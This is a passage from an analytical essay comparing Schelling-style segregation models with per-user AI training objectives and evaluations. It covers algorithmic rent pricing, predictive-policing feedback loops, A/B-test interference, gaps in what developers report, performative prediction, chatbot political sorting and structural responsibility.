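Estimates of the effect on actual rents vary. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that buildings with such software raised rents more in good times and cut them more in bad times, as better-informed landlords would. But the overall pattern of rents fitted joint pricing better than competition, and they estimated that this cost tenants about $25 more a month per flat. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated the extra cost at $70 a month per flat, or $3.8 billion in total for 2023. Both figures depend on an assumed model of how tenants choose between buildings.

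Settlements have resolved much of the litigation. By October 2025, 26 landlords, including Greystar, the country's largest, had agreed to pay tenants more than $141 million. That November the Justice Department proposed a settlement in which RealPage would pay no fine and admit no wrongdoing, but would have to stop using competitors' private data when recommending rents, use such data to train its models only if it was at least a year old, and accept a monitor. These terms restrict the data but not the goal of raising landlords' income. The business model best explains the original omission, since landlords, not tenants, pay for the software.

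### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Police forces have used software to forecast where crime will occur and then sent patrols there. The force is the agent, and the target the software predicts is the number of crimes that will be recorded in each place. Such forecasts can leave out how the force's own activity affects those records. The effect is large for drug offences because officers find them mostly in the places they search.

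Suppose districts A and B have equally many drug offences, but police have patrolled A more and so recorded 60 offences there and 40 in B. Forecasting from these records, the force sends 60 per cent of its patrols to A. If discoveries are proportional to patrols, A will again account for 60 per cent of recorded offences the next year, so the forecast will look accurate and the imbalance will continue year after year.

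A small but real difference in offences can lead to a large difference in patrols. Suppose area A has 10 per cent more offences than area B, both start with equal patrols, and each year's patrols are allocated in proportion to the previous year's records. After one year, A has 1.1 times as many recorded offences as B. In the second year, A gets 1.1 times as many patrols and each patrol finds 1.1 times as many offences, so the ratio rises to 1.21. After eight years, A gets 68 per cent of the patrols although it has 52 per cent of the offences, and after 25 years it gets more than 90 per cent of the patrols.

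Dividing each district's discoveries by its patrols would remove the error. Danielle Ensign and colleagues analysed this kind of runaway loop in 2018 and proposed a similar correction. They found that crimes reported by residents weaken the loop but don't eliminate it alone.

Researchers found the problem by comparing police records with evidence from other sources. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied a published algorithm from the company PredPol to drug records from Oakland, California. Survey data suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the algorithm would have sent officers mainly to poor and non-white districts, targeting Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. This was a simulation, and PredPol said that it did not forecast drug crime. A later randomised trial in Los Angeles, by researchers connected with the company, found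 no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests between days when software chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did, but analysts who use the same records may make the same errors as the software.

The forecasts were about places, so a critic looking for individualistic units would have found nothing wrong. But the forecasts left out police patrols as a cause of recorded crime. Anyone who listed what could change the number of recorded offences would have thought of patrols, but a developer who received only a table of crimes, dates and addresses had no data on them. In this case, the limits of the data explain the omission better than the choice of units or the business model does.

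### Ethnic origin in a liveability score

The Leefbaarometer, or "liveability meter", is the Dutch interior ministry's index of how good each neighbourhood is to live in. It scores areas of 200 by 200 metres, and municipalities use it in planning. The ministry is the main agent, and the target is quality of life as reflected in surveys and people's housing choices.

Vybornova and Verma recount that version 2.0 used residents' ethnic origin as a predictor from 2014 to 2020. Its indicators included the share of "non-Western" residents and the shares with Moroccan, Surinamese, Turkish, or central and eastern European origins. Higher shares lowered the score. If each percentage point took off 0.02, an area where one of these shares fell from 30 to 10 per cent would gain 0.4 points even if its housing had not improved.

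Defenders said that the index recorded a correlation and did not blame anybody. If disadvantaged groups tend to live in neglected areas, their presence could help the government find places that need investment. This is a reasonable defence of a tool for allocating investment. But the ministry also encouraged municipalities to consult the index when applying a law that Rotterdam first used in 2006. The law lets a city bar people on low incomes who have lived there for less than six years from moving into designated neighbourhoods. Whether residents cause the poor conditions or merely live with them matters a great deal for that use.

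The index left out whatever had brought disadvantaged people to these areas, such as discrimination by employers or landlords. Some of the surveys it used asked whether having a Turkish or Moroccan neighbour affected the respondent's quality of life, so residents' prejudice against their neighbours could count against the area.

This was visible without an experiment because the indicators were explicit. After public protests and parliamentary debates, the developers removed the most overt ones from version 3.0. The remaining indicators may still carry some of the same information, as with the law students' exam scores.

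The ministry sold nothing and scored areas instead of people, so neither a commercial motive nor individual scoring would have predicted its use of ethnic origin. It more likely used ethnic origin because census categories and survey answers were readily available. Scoring areas does predict a different omission. When the law keeps a family out of one neighbourhood, that neighbourhood's score doesn't include what happens to them where they live instead.

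## What evaluations measure and at what level

The Dutch liveability index scores one small square of a city at a time, so it misses what happens to families the law keeps out of that square. People who test AI systems also have to choose whether to examine a model's answers, watch people use it, or study a town, market or country where many people use it.

### Outputs, users and society

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, proposes three layers of evaluation: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. It uses misinformation as an example. A capability test might put 1,000 factual questions to a model and count the false answers. A study of human interaction would check whether people believe those answers, which may depend on who is asking and whether the product labels the model's output. A study of systemic impact might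 look for a change in public trust in the media, which also depends on whether a country has fact-checkers and other sources that people consider authoritative. The error rate alone is therefore not enough to work out the harm.

The idea comes from safety engineering. Engineers used to test each part of a system separately, but a complex system can cause an accident even when every part works as intended.

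Weidinger and colleagues also collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they knew of in October 2023. Most tested capabilities, and few covered users or society. The group suspected that developers had contributed to the imbalance, because the results published with big launches were mostly about capabilities. Two later papers describe a similar situation. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), safety evaluations still focus on isolated outputs and fixed sets of test questions. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write that researchers routinely test what single models can do but have hardly explored how models behave in large groups. Neither paper includes a count of evaluations, so the balance may have improved since 2023.

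An evaluation can address a high level, such as society, while measuring a small unit, such as the individual. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) relies heavily on randomised trials and long-term studies of users in its section on societal evaluation. Such a trial can follow thousands of people for a year and still record only what happened to each of them, not whether they affected one another. Conversely, Weidinger and colleagues place homogenisation at the level of systemic impact, although stored answers are enough to measure it.

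### A test that finds a benefit where there is none

Suppose a company that runs a job website wants to know whether an AI writing assistant helps people find work. The website serves many towns, each with 100 applicants for 30 jobs, and applicants with the assistant are twice as likely to be hired as those without it. In an A/B test, the company gives the assistant to half the applicants in every town. In each town, the 50 applicants with the assistant get 20 of the 30 jobs, so 40 per cent of them find work, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The company concludes that the assistant raises a person's chances by 20 percentage points and gives it to everyone. Now 30 per cent of applicants find work, the same share as before the assistant existed.

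The test went wrong because the applicants with the assistant took jobs from the applicants without it. This breaks the no-interference assumption, and the error is easy to write down. Let Y(z, p) be the percentage of people who find work, where z is 1 for those with the assistant and 0 for those without, and p is the share of applicants who have it. The test measured

Y(1, ½) − Y(0, ½) = 40 − 20 = 20

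but the website needed to know

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 30 − 30 = 0

*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls this second quantity the global treatment effect, the difference between giving something to everyone and giving it to no one. A smaller test would not have helped, because if only one applicant in each town had the assistant, the others would lose very little but the measured gain would be almost 30 points.

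Interference can also hide an effect. Suppose a new recommendation algorithm shows some of a platform's users more recent videos, and they watch more of them. If both the new and the old algorithm learn from this viewing, the old one may start to recommend recent videos too, which shrinks the difference between the two groups. In the field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), only 10 per cent of users received the treatment. This limited the feedback but did not remove it, so the paper presents its estimates as lower bounds. That is reasonable when spillovers make the groups more alike, but on the job website they made the groups less alike, and the estimate was far too high. As *ML-assisted Randomization Tests for Detecting Treatment Effects in A/B Experiments* (2025) notes, the error can go either way, so an evaluator has to know how people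 affect one another before correcting for it.

### Randomising towns and weeks

The job website could have randomised towns instead of applicants. If it gave the assistant to everyone in half the towns and to no one in the others, 30 per cent of applicants would find work in both groups of towns, and the test would correctly show no effect. It could also add towns where half the applicants have the assistant. Of the applicants without it, 30 per cent would find work in towns where nobody has it but only 20 per cent in the mixed towns, so the spillover is a loss of 10 percentage points.

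Another option is to switch the assistant on for everyone in some weeks and off in others, which engineers call a switchback test. This works if the effects of one week are over by the next. If people hired in a week with the assistant fill jobs that would have been open a week later, the assistant also affects the next week's results, which biases the comparison.

Randomising whole groups makes a test less precise, because people in the same town have a lot in common. Statisticians estimate the loss with the formula

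design effect = 1 + (m − 1)·ρ

where m is the number of people in each group and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 10,000 applicants in 100 towns and a ρ of only 0.05, the design effect is 5.95. The test is then about as precise as one with 1,680 unrelated people.

Social media companies have good reason to accept this loss of precision, because their users constantly influence each other. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method at Kuaishou, a Chinese platform with hundreds of millions of users. The researchers build a network in which two people have a stronger link the more they follow, message or share videos with each other. An algorithm divides the network into clusters with few links between them, and the company randomises the clusters. Standard algorithms tend to produce some enormous clusters, so this one penalises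 large clusters and splits any that exceed a limit, typically between 0.1 and 1 per cent of all users. To recover some precision, the researchers use people's behaviour before the test to predict and remove differences unrelated to the treatment. They report that in an experiment on sharing, the method substantially reduced spillovers compared with randomising individual users.

A chatbot company would find this harder. Its users compete for the same jobs and read each other's essays, but the company has no record of who affects whom. It could randomise cities or schools, but an effect on a national election or a whole profession may leave no unaffected group for comparison. And if people slowly lose a skill, switching the chatbot off for a week won't bring it back. For effects like these, Weidinger and colleagues suggest releasing a system in stages, running pilot studies, assessing the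 impact afterwards, and using forecasts or simulations. All of these require stronger assumptions than a randomised test.

Some population properties can be measured without a new experimental design. In an ordinary A/B test, a developer can compare how similar the answers are within each group. If a company misses a loss of variety in its A/B tests, it is because nobody made this comparison. Doshi and Hauser made nearly the same comparison with their short stories, and found a loss of variety in an experiment that randomised individual writers.

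### What developers publish

The study by Reuel and colleagues has the most detailed figures on what developers report. They scored every report from 0 to 3 in each of seven categories. A report gets 0 if it contains no evaluation in that category, 1 for a vague statement that the developer checks for a problem, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly. For energy and money, naming the hardware can earn a 1, because others could use it to estimate the amounts. Two people independently scored 390 items and gave the same score to 85 per cent of them.

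| Category | Share of 186 developer reports that cover it | Evaluations by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial cost | 46% | 164 |
| Environmental cost | 41% | 154 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 35% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 8% | 0 |

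The last column counts a source once for each model it tested, so its figures are much larger than the number of sources. About half of outsiders' work is on sensitive content, which is also what developers cover most often.

Reuel and colleagues give average scores of 0.77 for developers and 2.64 for outsiders. The 186 reports issued with new models must average less than 0.77, because academic developers averaged 0.77 in them, companies and non-profits 0.56, and government bodies 0.36. Weighting the study's quarterly averages by the number of models gives 0.56. The developers' figure is probably higher because it includes 191 scores for results that developers published after release, which tend to be more detailed. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-3.5 without a report and published fairness results a year and a half later. The 191 scores would have to average about 2.2 to raise the average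 from 0.56 to 0.77.

Even the corrected averages, 0.56 for developers and 2.64 for outside studies, are not directly comparable. A developer's report scores 0 for every category it omits, whereas outside studies are in the sample because they evaluated something. Developers covered a category in 429 of 1,302 possible cases and averaged about 1.7 in those. More than half of the gap therefore comes from omitted categories, and the rest from less detailed reporting. The outside papers had also passed peer review, which usually requires a description of the method. The gap can hold in only six of the seven categories, not all seven as Reuel and colleagues write, because there were no outside evaluations of working conditions.

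None of the seven categories covers society. The taxonomy that Reuel and colleagues use has a level for people and society, with topics such as trust, inequality and the concentration of authority. They exclude it because these effects depend on how people deploy a model, whereas developers control the seven categories and can often assess them before anyone builds a product. This is a fair way to judge developers, but it means that a report would be rated the same with or without an excellent study of the labour market.

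Some developers study AI's effects on society, but they may publish the results separately from the report that accompanies a model, so a customer choosing between two models might have to look for them. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) give the example of the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how benefits and harms are distributed as different sectors adopt AI.

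### Why environmental reporting fell

A constant choice of units can't explain a decline in reporting, and reporting on environmental cost declined steeply. By the study's quarterly figures, the 17 models released in 2022 averaged 1.71 for environmental cost. The average was 0.58 in 2023, 0.65 in 2024, and 0.23 for the 47 models released in the first nine months of 2025.

A change in which companies were releasing models explains some of the fall. Anthropic and Mistral, which released their first models in 2023, scored 0 on all 20 of their releases, whereas Meta averaged 2.75 across its eight. But leaving out Anthropic and Mistral raises the 2023 to 2025 average only from 0.51 to 0.58. Reuel and colleagues also found that some companies' own reports on social impact had become rarer and less detailed over time.

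The researchers interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models, and reputation came up as well as sales and regulation. One interviewee, at a for-profit company, said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies reported nothing because they didn't want to look bad. Another described bias as something "we downplay" in the current political climate. The researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts, so these remarks don't show how common such reasoning is, but they fit the timing. Worries about reputation can also increase reporting. Interviewees said that companies test heavily for toxic output because it could embarrass them.

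Incentives explain the fall in environmental reporting better than the choice of units does. Training on ratings of single answers became more common over the same period, but it gives a company no reason to stop publishing its electricity use.

Environmental damage is an unusual harm because a developer can calculate it without studying how users affect each other or anyone else. The history of its disclosure shows that companies can stop reporting something they know how to measure. That history doesn't explain why they neglect effects they have never reported, because there is no earlier period of reporting to compare with.

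Interviewees also mentioned difficulty, and one said sensitive content was easier to define and measure than the other categories, which were "fairly nebulous". *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) makes the same point about real-world safety in general, where many questions still have no valid and reliable evaluation. Outsiders cannot find out some facts however good their methods are. Only the developer knows how many people labelled its data, where they live and what it paid them, which probably explains the zero in the table.

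### What researchers know how to measure

Academic researchers' measures also have gaps, even though these researchers have no model to sell. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 257 computing papers and extracted 791 measures of whether AI systems follow ethical principles such as fairness and privacy. Of these measures, 57 per cent applied to the model, 43 per cent to its output, 25 per cent to the interaction between users and output, and 16 per cent to the data, and a measure could count in more than one category. Few measures covered a whole system, and most of those were about energy use.

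They also sorted the measures by type of harm. Just over a quarter (205) concerned harm to "social systems", but all of these were about either the environment or what Rismani and colleagues call information loss, and none dealt with cultural, socio-economic or political harm. About two-thirds of the 205 measured transparency, such as how well a user understands a model's decision.

The zero needs some qualification. Rismani and colleagues classified each measure by the way its source presented it, and at least one measure of a cultural effect ended up under another heading. That measure, commonality, indicates whether a platform's users collectively encounter content that gives them a shared cultural experience. The review also searched only computing papers, up to August 2023, so it would not have included an economist's study of wages in towns that adopted AI. It therefore shows what computer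 scientists could measure by then, and other disciplines may have known how to measure more.

Nearly half of the measures were about fairness, and many of these compare groups, for example the shares of male and female applicants whom a bank approves for loans. Calculating these shares requires many decisions, so evaluators do look beyond individual users. However, an approval rate is still an average of separate decisions, so it can reveal discrimination between groups but not whether every bank rejects the same people.

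Most of the measures also describe a single moment. None of the papers discussed how to use its measure for long-term monitoring, although a few tracked energy use or emissions over time. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to harm users later experienced.

Records of actual harm have a different gap. They depend on what people report, so they don't show how common each harm is. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) analysed 499 incidents from two public databases and found that most harmed people other than the system's user. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds found that the vast majority harmed the user. Li and colleagues take the difference as a sign that generative AI does harm in different ways, often through deliberate misuse. When a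 report left it unclear whether anyone had been harmed, they coded the worst case.

The databases contain many harms to non-users, but Li and colleagues point out that they tend to miss harm that builds up gradually, such as a loss of creativity or critical thinking, because both define an incident as a single event. A forged video fits that definition because it has a date and a victim, while a country's essays become too similar over time, on no particular day. The unit of recording does produce the gap here, and a commercial motive doesn't explain it, since the people who maintain the databases have no model sales to protect. Difficulty is harder to rule out as a cause, because an event is much easier to report than a trend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related problem with AI agents, where researchers worry about collusion and correlated failures but have little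 evidence on how often either happens.

### When averages hide individuals

Some critics have the opposite complaint, that evaluations pay too little attention to individuals. Cha (2026) argues in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that the usual audits suit a model that treats everyone alike but not one that adapts to each user. Auditors typically test a model with no memory of earlier conversations. They define harm for broad groups, such as women or Black users, and assume that harm stays the same over time.

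Suppose an assistant learns a user's ethnic background and starts recommending films from that culture. Half of the users from that background enjoy this and rate the assistant one point higher, while the other half feel stereotyped and rate it one point lower. The group's average rating doesn't change, so an audit that compares group averages would find nothing wrong. One person's reaction can also change over time. In one of Cha's examples, a user at first appreciates food recommendations from their own culture but later finds them reductive.

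Cha objects to the remedy of letting the system learn what each person considers harmful, because it would place the greatest burden on people from minorities, who would have to correct the system more often and reveal more about themselves. She would rather give users and communities ways to report and discuss harm while they use a system. Her position paper doesn't measure how much harm current audits miss.

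Averaging over prompts can also hide harm. Suppose one model's answers all score 0.1 on a harm scale from 0 to 1, while another model's answers score 0 on nine prompts out of ten and 1 on the tenth. Both models average 0.1, but only the second gives seriously harmful answers. Averaging only the worst tenth of each model's answers would reveal the difference. *SHARP* (2026) takes this approach, on the grounds that worst-case failures drive social harm more than average behaviour does.

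These criticisms are compatible with the complaint that evaluators neglect society, since an average omits both which people a system harms and how people affect one another. But the two problems need different remedies. Cha deals with harms that users can recognise and report themselves, so better reporting by individuals would help the offended film viewer. It would do little for an applicant who loses a job to somebody whose assistant wrote a better cover letter, because the applicant doesn't know the assistant was involved and so can't report it.

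### What "systemic risk" covers in EU law

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models pose a "systemic risk". This means a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the harm must be able to spread at scale. The law presumes that a model belongs to this most capable group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

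The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to help developers comply. It names four risks that developers who follow it must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. These risks are systemic mainly because of how much damage they could do. One user with one dangerous answer could cause a disaster, so testers can learn a lot by studying a single person with a single model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a measure of this kind, which compares the malicious tasks that people can accomplish with and without a model's help.

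The code also asks developers to look for other systemic risks, including risks to society as a whole. A slow loss of variety could in principle qualify, but a developer would have to identify it, and the Act's definition covers only risks specific to highly capable models. Ten employers using the same model can all reject the same qualified applicant even if the model is small enough to run on a laptop, so this harm is not specific to highly capable models.

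Raman and colleagues criticise the code for giving priority to "serious incidents and malfunctions" over the aggregate effects of biased outputs. An incident here is a single event, as it is in the databases Li and colleagues used. Raman and colleagues don't think regulators can prescribe fair outcomes for a model with thousands of uses, so they recommend that regulators first require more information. Companies that build products with a model would evaluate its effects on their own users, and the model's suppliers would disclose who their customers are. Someone with that list could count how many employers in a city use the same model to screen applicants.

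## Where the comparison with urban economics fails

A supplier of screening software could see that forty of its customers had rejected the same applicant, although none of those employers could see it alone. Nobody on Schelling's checkerboard is in that position. The comparison between segregation models and per-user objectives ignores this difference and several others. It rests on four premises:

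1. A training objective represents users in the way that a segregation model represents households.
2. Users act separately, as households do, and nobody decides the combined result.
3. AI developers and urban economists both lack ways to represent the effects that individuals have on one another.
4. Both leave out the same kind of cause, namely institutions that deliberately restrict what people can choose.

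If all four held, we should expect developers to repeat the mistake that Vybornova and Verma attribute to segregation researchers, and explain the effects of institutions as the result of individual preference. None of the four holds as stated, but some fail in ways that make the worry about AI more serious.

### Describing behaviour and producing it

Raising the threshold of Schelling's households from 50 to 90 per cent would have made his model a worse guide to Chicago, but it would not have caused anyone there to move. A segregation model does harm only if somebody believes it and acts on it, and there is little evidence that this has happened. A chatbot's per-user objective can do harm without anyone drawing a false conclusion about society, because when a developer changes the reward model, millions of people may get different answers after the next update.

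Descriptive models can also change what they describe, as in a well-documented case from finance. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a set price on or before a set date. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published a theory of what options should cost, and the first modern options exchange opened in Chicago. According to *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003), the theory succeeded because the market changed to fit its assumptions and because traders used it to profit from mispriced options, not because it described an existing pattern in prices.

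MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, calls this influence performativity and distinguishes degrees of it. In the weakest, people use a model. In a stronger one, their use of it affects the world. In the strongest, that effect makes the world more like the model. Using a model can also make the world less like it, as when an app reports that a road is quiet and drivers fill it. MacKenzie denies that traders could have made just any formula come true. If Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and published prices twice as high, buyers who relied on them would have kept losing money, and the formula would soon have fallen out of use.

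Bier cites MacKenzie's work in her critique of Schelling, but Schelling's model has no comparable record. Research on preferences reached the Supreme Court in *Freeman v. Pitts*, which is performativity in MacKenzie's weakest sense. There is no good evidence that it changed the outcome, let alone made DeKalb County more like Schelling's model. Strong effects may be rare even in economics. *Questioning the performativity thesis* (2009) examines the US government's auctions of radio spectrum, often cited as a case of economists remaking a market, and concludes that the auctions did not make auction theory true.

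Machine learning has a mathematical version of the problem. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied models whose predictions change the data on which developers later judge them. Let Risk(θ, D) be the average error of model θ on data D, and let D(θ) be the data that appear once θ is in use. If φ is the model in use now, the error of its replacement θ will be

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [ Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ)) ]

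In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) use this equation to separate learning from steering. A developer can lower the error by learning more about people as they are, which reduces the term before the plus sign. The bracket measures steering, which lowers the error by changing people to fit the model better.

A hypothetical website recommends one kind of video to all of its 100 users. At first, 60 prefer cooking and 40 prefer news, but half of those who see the kind they don't prefer come to prefer it. If the website recommends cooking, it is wrong about 40 people at first and 20 later, so steering has removed 20 errors. Because 80 people now prefer cooking, a developer who retrains on the new data will recommend it again. If the website had started with news, its errors would have fallen from 60 to 30. With 70 people then preferring news, a developer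 who retrained would have kept recommending it. Cooking produces fewer errors, but a developer who started with news would never learn this from the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such situations to echo chambers.

In Chicago, a bank changed what people ended up with by refusing loans, and a modeller, who was someone else, recorded the result as their preference. The company that runs this website does both, which may also make its users more alike. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) cites a 2018 finding by Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt that training a recommender on data from people who had already seen its recommendations made users' behaviour more similar without making them better off.

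A single round of chatbot training has no such loop because it uses a fixed set of prompts. The loop can appear when the developer gathers new ratings from people whose tastes an earlier version of the chatbot helped shape.

### The provider as a lender

Each household on the checkerboard decides only for itself. Chatbot users do much the same, but the provider applies one policy to millions of people. It can store their answers, compare them, and test a change in some towns before introducing it everywhere. In these respects, the provider is more like the Federal Housing Administration than a household.

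The closest counterpart in housing to a per-user objective is therefore a lender's credit score, rather than a segregation model. The score rates one applicant at a time and has no term for how a refusal affects the neighbors. It may even omit harm to the applicant. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that when someone defaults on a loan, the lender loses money and the borrower becomes poorer, but developers typically model only the lender's loss.

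*Performative Power* (2022) makes a company's ability to steer people part of the analysis, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a measure of it:

P = max over f of (1/n) · Σ_u E[ dist( z(u), z_f(u) ) ]

Here f is an action open to the company, n is the number of people, z(u) is person u's data without the action, z_f(u) is that person's data with it, and dist measures how much the two differ. E averages over chance. On the video website, starting with news instead of cooking would leave 50 of the 100 users with a different preference. If each changed preference counts as a distance of 1, the company's performative power is at least 0.5. One family's departure can also have a large effect, as on the street of twenty homes, but the family could not have planned that effect.

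An AI provider could easily compare its own system's answers, but it would need outside data or new research to find harm to people who never used its product. Similarly, a bank may not know where the families it refused loans ended up living.

### What rents do that a score doesn't

Urban economists can represent much of what Schelling left out. Davis and colleagues know of only one earlier explicit attempt to combine his bounded neighbourhood and his checkerboard in a single model, by Zhang in 2011. They note that Zhang's model left out housing supply and differences in how much price matters to each group. Economists who include these two factors can show how a popular neighbourhood becomes more expensive until some people go elsewhere.

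A simple per-user objective has no equivalent of rent. In urban economics, rising rents turn people away from a crowded neighbourhood even though no household takes account of the others. But when students ask an AI system for an essay topic, a popular topic scores as high for the thousandth student as it did for the first. The criticism that a model ignores how individuals affect one another therefore applies more to this kind of objective than to urban economics.

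Rents solve only part of the problem. Newcomers pay for space but not for making a neighbour more likely to leave, and high rents keep poor families out. It is also a little unfair to compare the best models in one field with the simplest formula in another. Kleinberg and Raghavan analysed how two firms respond to each other's choice of algorithm, and Kuaishou's engineers randomise clusters of users because they expect spillovers.

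So both fields have the necessary ideas, but these help only if somebody uses them when making decisions. A bank can ignore an excellent model of neighbourhoods and keep scoring one applicant at a time, and a chatbot developer can likewise ignore a model of monoculture.

### Harm that nobody planned

People deliberately created much of the segregation in American cities, for example through covenants and school attendance zones. Bier complains that Schelling's framing "removes the racism from racial segregation". That objection has less force against a similar account of homogenisation, because nobody at a chatbot company has to want a thousand students to write the same essay. (Other AI harms may well be deliberate, as the Justice Department alleged in the RealPage case.)

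Homogenisation therefore resembles Schelling's boards in that the result need not match anyone's intention, but it can come about differently. Schelling's households separate because each move changes the neighbourhood for the next household. Students who receive the same topic needn't affect one another, because the similarity comes from their shared provider. The provider's policy is closer to a structural cause, but without the intent behind a covenant.

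*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes a process much closer to Schelling's. If Democrats and Republicans prefer different chatbots, and each company trains on ratings from its own users, the chatbots may drift apart politically. That would give users more reason to choose chatbots along party lines. In an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money.

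To test the effect of feedback, Törnberg and colleagues trained paired copies of three models on simulated ratings. One copy's audience was 90 per cent Democratic, and the other's was 90 per cent Republican. The researchers then asked both copies 160 survey questions that divide the parties and were not used in training. The copies chose different answers to between 12 and 41 per cent of the questions on average, depending on the model. In every run, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats.

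Törnberg and colleagues also simulated 5,000 users choosing among four chatbots. Small initial differences grew, although no simulated company aimed for a political position. When the researchers shuffled the users' feedback before it reached the chatbots, the divergence largely disappeared, so sorting alone was not enough to cause it. Whether small differences grow depends on how strongly users respond to political differences and how strongly the chatbots respond to feedback. The researchers chose the 90 per cent audiences as a stress test, and they haven't shown that people would notice and respond to the differences that training produced.

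### Who is responsible

In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2003) uses a housing example to ask who is responsible for a harm that nobody intends. A developer buys the building where Sandy, a single mother, lives with her two children. She has a steady job in a suburban mall but can't afford the few flats nearby. She spends her savings on a down payment for a car so that she can live further away, and finds a small flat 45 minutes' drive from work. Then she learns that the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit, which she doesn't have. She may become homeless, although everyone involved has followed ordinary rules.

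Young contrasts two ideas of responsibility. Under a liability model, we look back for someone whose voluntary action caused the harm, and finding that person usually clears everyone else. Under political responsibility, everybody who takes part in the processes that produce an injustice, sometimes including its victims, must work together to change those processes, but they have considerable discretion about how. Political responsibility does not replace blame, and Young wants banks that practise redlining to be blamed and punished.

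If we hold students responsible for the similarity of their essays, we might tell them to ask the chatbot for a more unusual topic. A student who does this may give up a better topic mostly for the benefit of others, without knowing which topics they received. If we hold the provider responsible, it can change how the chatbot chooses among good topics for everyone at once. But schools may have set the same narrow assignment, which neither students nor the provider can change. In hiring, a software company could make its models less likely to reject the same people, but it couldn't create jobs for everyone qualified. When several parties contribute to a problem, looking for the one at fault gives each of them a reason to blame the others.

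The liability model may also discourage measurement. Young notes that people can usually reduce or escape blame by showing that they were excusably ignorant. A provider might therefore prefer not to compare its answers across users. A court could find this ignorance inexcusable if the provider had stored the answers. But political responsibility avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on proving what the provider knew.

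In *Pure, Avoidable, and Deliberate Structural Injustice*, Maeve McKeown (2024) objects to Young's claim that social structures exist only in people's actions. Property law gave Sandy's landlord power over her, and a financial interest in using it, before he decided to sell. McKeown argues that responsibility should centre on powerful people and organisations because they have more room to choose how they act and more ability to change the structure.

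Young also took power into account. She suggested that people consider their connection to an injustice, their power to change it, the privilege they gain from it and their interest in ending it. Still, McKeown's emphasis on power suits a provider that can alter millions of answers with one update, because it would be odd to treat that provider as just one participant among millions.

McKeown calls an injustice avoidable if powerful agents could remedy it but fail to, and deliberate if they keep it going because they benefit. Suppose a provider discovers that its models reject the same qualified applicants everywhere, but changes nothing because a remedy would lose it customers. Bufacchi objects that McKeown's account doesn't analyse intention enough or define injustice. Both gaps matter here. The provider knowingly excludes people, though it didn't set out to. Without a definition of injustice,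 it is also hard to separate being shut out of every job, which is plausibly an injustice, from a thousand dull essays, which may only be a loss.

### What one company can't correct

Competition weakens the case for placing responsibility mainly on the provider. In a simple model Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, a monopoly has the most performative power. Two firms with interchangeable services have none, because users can leave either firm if it tries to make them worse off.

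The harm can remain even when no single company has the power to prevent it. Imagine five equally popular chatbots that all recommend essay topic A. If one company splits its users evenly between A and B, the share of students with A falls only from 100 to 90 per cent. If users rate A slightly higher, some of those who get B may switch to another chatbot, so the company risks losing customers for a small improvement in variety.

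Real chatbots are not perfectly interchangeable. In the experiment on political sorting, 71 per cent of participants returned to a model they had previously preferred. This might reflect brand loyalty or a difference in quality, but either way a company could probably change some answers without losing all its users.

Törnberg and colleagues found that pooled feedback could prevent much of the political divergence. When two copies of a small model learned from separate audiences, they gave different answers to 31.9 per cent of questions. The figure fell to 16.9 per cent when half the feedback came from the whole population, and to 3.8 per cent when all of it did. They ran each version only once. If rival companies attract different political groups, pooling within one company may not be enough. The researchers suggest shared reference data and independent audits, which companies may resist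 to protect their data and keep their products distinctive. Someone would also have to decide whose preferences count in the shared data.

Another drawback of pooling is that it reduces divergence by making the models more alike. A regulator might create a monoculture by narrowing the gap between Democratic and Republican chatbots. The regulator would therefore need to measure both effects, because improving one property of the population can make another worse.

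### What survives

The analogy does hold for causes that a model leaves out. Their effects remain in the data, where people can mistake them for something else. For example, the effect of a refused loan can look like a household's preference. Similarly, an AI provider may leave out its own earlier decisions and mistake their effects for its users' tastes.

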